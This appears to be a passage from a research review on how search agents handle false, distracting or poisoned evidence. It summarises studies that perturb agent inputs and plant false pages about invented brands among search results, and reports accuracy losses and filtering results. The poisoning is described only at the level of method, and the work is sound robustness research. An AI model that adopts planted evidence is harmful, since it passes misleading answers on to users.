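### Correct answers from false documents

When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while the average for all twelve systems on BrowseComp-Plus was 0.3%. The difference arises because GPT-5-mini could already answer most of the HotpotQA questions without searching. In the closed-book control, which had no search tool, it answered 65.5% of them correctly, compared with 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. The false documents therefore lowered its HotpotQA accuracy by only about five percentage points.

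Memory is probably the main reason, but guessing also plays a part. Without any documents, the model scored 86.4% on questions that compare two things, which often have only two possible answers, and 59.6% on the others. Many of the false documents were also absurd to anyone who knew the subject, so the 60% doesn't show that the model would resist subtler errors.

An agent that searches badly can therefore score high on HotpotQA if its model can answer the questions without searching. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without a closed-book control. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem for the models tested here, but may not for later models trained on its answers.

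### True evidence for a neighbouring question

True evidence can mislead an agent, and a fact-checker would have no reason to remove it. For example, an agent asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture might find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and give that film as its answer. In August 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested this kind of error in *Lazy Grounding*. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each question into a similar one with a different answer. They then added documents that correctly answered the rewritten question, and asked the original one.

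Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each attempted 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with three runs per question without added documents and three with them. The added documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest fall was from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi on the benchmark xbench. The agents gave the neighbouring question's answer in 5.0% to 36.3% of runs with added documents, depending on the model and benchmark. There is no matching rate for the runs without them, and some of those answers might have occurred anyway, because confusing two similar questions is a natural mistake.

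Agents didn't always open the added documents that appeared in their search results. In 100 traced runs per model on xbench, these documents appeared every time, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. Gemini's accuracy on xbench fell by just 3.3 points. On BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the correct one.

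An added document can also mislead the search without supplying the final answer, and an adoption rate doesn't count this kind of error. In one run, Tongyi had to find a compound's identification number in the chemical database PubChem. It recognised that the added figure, 325.8, was a molecular weight, not an identification number. It then searched for a compound with that weight and gave that compound's number, which was wrong.

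When the agent sees the document may also matter. Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer for 15 of 100 questions when the document appeared late in the search and for 9 when it appeared early, but a difference this small could be chance. Telling GPT-5 mini to compare what each piece of evidence supports with the exact question reduced adoption from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the added documents barely changed (52.0% to 53.7%).

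### Edits outside the retrieved text

Agents also rely on text they didn't retrieve. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) edited the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the notes carried over from earlier turns and the descriptions of the agent's tools. In each of these four places, it removed needed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors, for a total of 12 kinds of edit. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work) and Toolathlon (software tools). Every model scored lower after the edits, with average relative losses of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, the losses ranged from 2.5% for Kimi K3 to 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

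Xu and colleagues conclude that where information is altered matters more than how, but their evidence is thin. They compared pairs of edits by correlating how much each disrupted the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for two edits in the same place, 0.37 for two edits of the same type in different places, and 0.39 for edits that shared neither. The difference between the first two averages has a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.15. The correlations also show only whether two edits tend to disrupt the same tasks, not how much damage either does. The most damaging place to edit was the written procedure on APEX-Agents but the user's request on Toolathlon.

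To see why agents fail to recover, Xu and colleagues read the transcripts of all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the edited one. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into later work. The sample includes only failures, from the model with the largest loss on APEX-Agents, so it doesn't show how often agents notice an error and correct it.

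In another example, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The researchers had deleted the buyer's valuation multiple from the carried-over notes, but the multiple still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could search. The agent searched the deck only for a different figure and reported $2,097.0 million instead of $5,871.6 million.

### Filtering results before reading them

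Many agents read the top few results of each search in full, so a distractor near the top goes into the context. In *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the agent first sees the title and a short extract of each of ten results, then chooses which to open. In tests with QwQ-32B on six question sets, published in October 2026, this agent opened 3.1 documents per question, compared with 7.7 for a version that only chose how many of the top results to read.

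To test the filter, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the results that lacked the answer with lower-ranked documents on the same topic. They always kept the results that contained the answer. These are the exact-match scores, in per cent:

| What the agent reads | No replacement | 30% replaced | 50% replaced | 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own choice from previews | 41.6 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
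| As many top results as it chooses | 36.9 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 33.4 |
| Top three results | 37.5 | 38.2 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| All ten results | 35.3 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 36.9 |

The agent with previews opened fewer than 8% of the added distractors, which is good evidence that it could filter them. Its steady accuracy is weaker evidence, because the agent that read all ten results also did slightly better after the heaviest replacement. The new documents may therefore have been less distracting than the ones they replaced. The test included no false documents, and a false document could have a convincing preview.

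An agent can still give the wrong answer after opening the document that supports the right one. Xiao and Yu ran trials with the wrong document listed first. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the right document, and in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document.

### Whether more searching repairs errors

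More searching corrects an error if it brings in independent evidence and the agent acts on that evidence, but compounds the error if the agent bases later queries on it.

Suppose 20% of documents are false and a question depends on two facts. An agent that reads one document per fact gets both facts right 0.8² = 64% of the time. If it reads three independent documents per fact and follows the majority, it gets each fact right 89.6% of the time and both right 80% of the time. If the three documents for each fact all copy one source, it still gets both right 64% of the time.

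Some agents benefit from reading more than one document. In the tests by Rousseau and colleagues, an agent that relied on a single document per question would score about halfway between its clean and all-false results when half the documents were false. GPT-5-mini at medium effort scored 68.2%, above its halfway point of 56%, possibly because it compared documents or used its memory to choose between them. SpiqaDR scored 33.5%, almost exactly halfway. The generator did not make the false documents agree with one another, so the true ones were easier to pick out than they would be among pages repeating the same false claim.

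Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents on shopping questions, with false pages about invented brands among the search results. In a direct comparison, two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, recommended these brands less often when they searched and opened pages than when they received the top pages all at once. But the ten agents found new evidence about the brand from an independent source in only about 2% of runs with an ordinary prompt and 17% with one that urged caution. With the cautious prompt, an agent first accepted a brand and then found such evidence in only 23 runs. It dropped the brand in 17 of them, which is encouraging, but 23 runs are far too few to give a reliable rate.

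Finding more documents doesn't help if the agent doesn't open them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* put a model's own earlier wrong answer into the conversation and let the model search the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Returning 20 results per search instead of 5 raised recall of answer-bearing documents by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). In a smaller experiment with a page containing the answer placed at the top of the first results, the two agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

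Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked much better. Compared with a neutral passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Although Nemotron had the passage from the start, in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 of 26 times. For this agent, a rule for when to stop might have helped more than better search results.

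Feedback after every step doesn't guarantee recovery either. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that planned one step at a time with agents that planned the whole task in advance. When HotpotQA searches returned only one result, Gemini 3 Flash lost 19.0 points with step-by-step planning and 6.5 with advance planning. Across the study, step-by-step planning had no consistent advantage.

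Xiao and Yu provide the clearest evidence of compounding. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42.0 points, and the share of runs in which its searches returned any evidence against the suggestion fell by 41.0 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved such evidence as often as without the suggestion but still lost 15.2 points of accuracy, while Opus 5 lost none. Earlier failures can also make an agent persist with the same search strategy. After ten unproductive steps, Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely to change its strategy than after an equally long neutral history. For Opus 5, the difference was 15.0 points.

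*Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) proposes limiting the damage with a memory that records which later steps relied on each claim. If new evidence refutes a claim, the system corrects it, discards the steps that depended on it and resumes the search from the corrected point. The agent must still find the contradicting evidence, and the agents that Bi and colleagues tested seldom looked for it.
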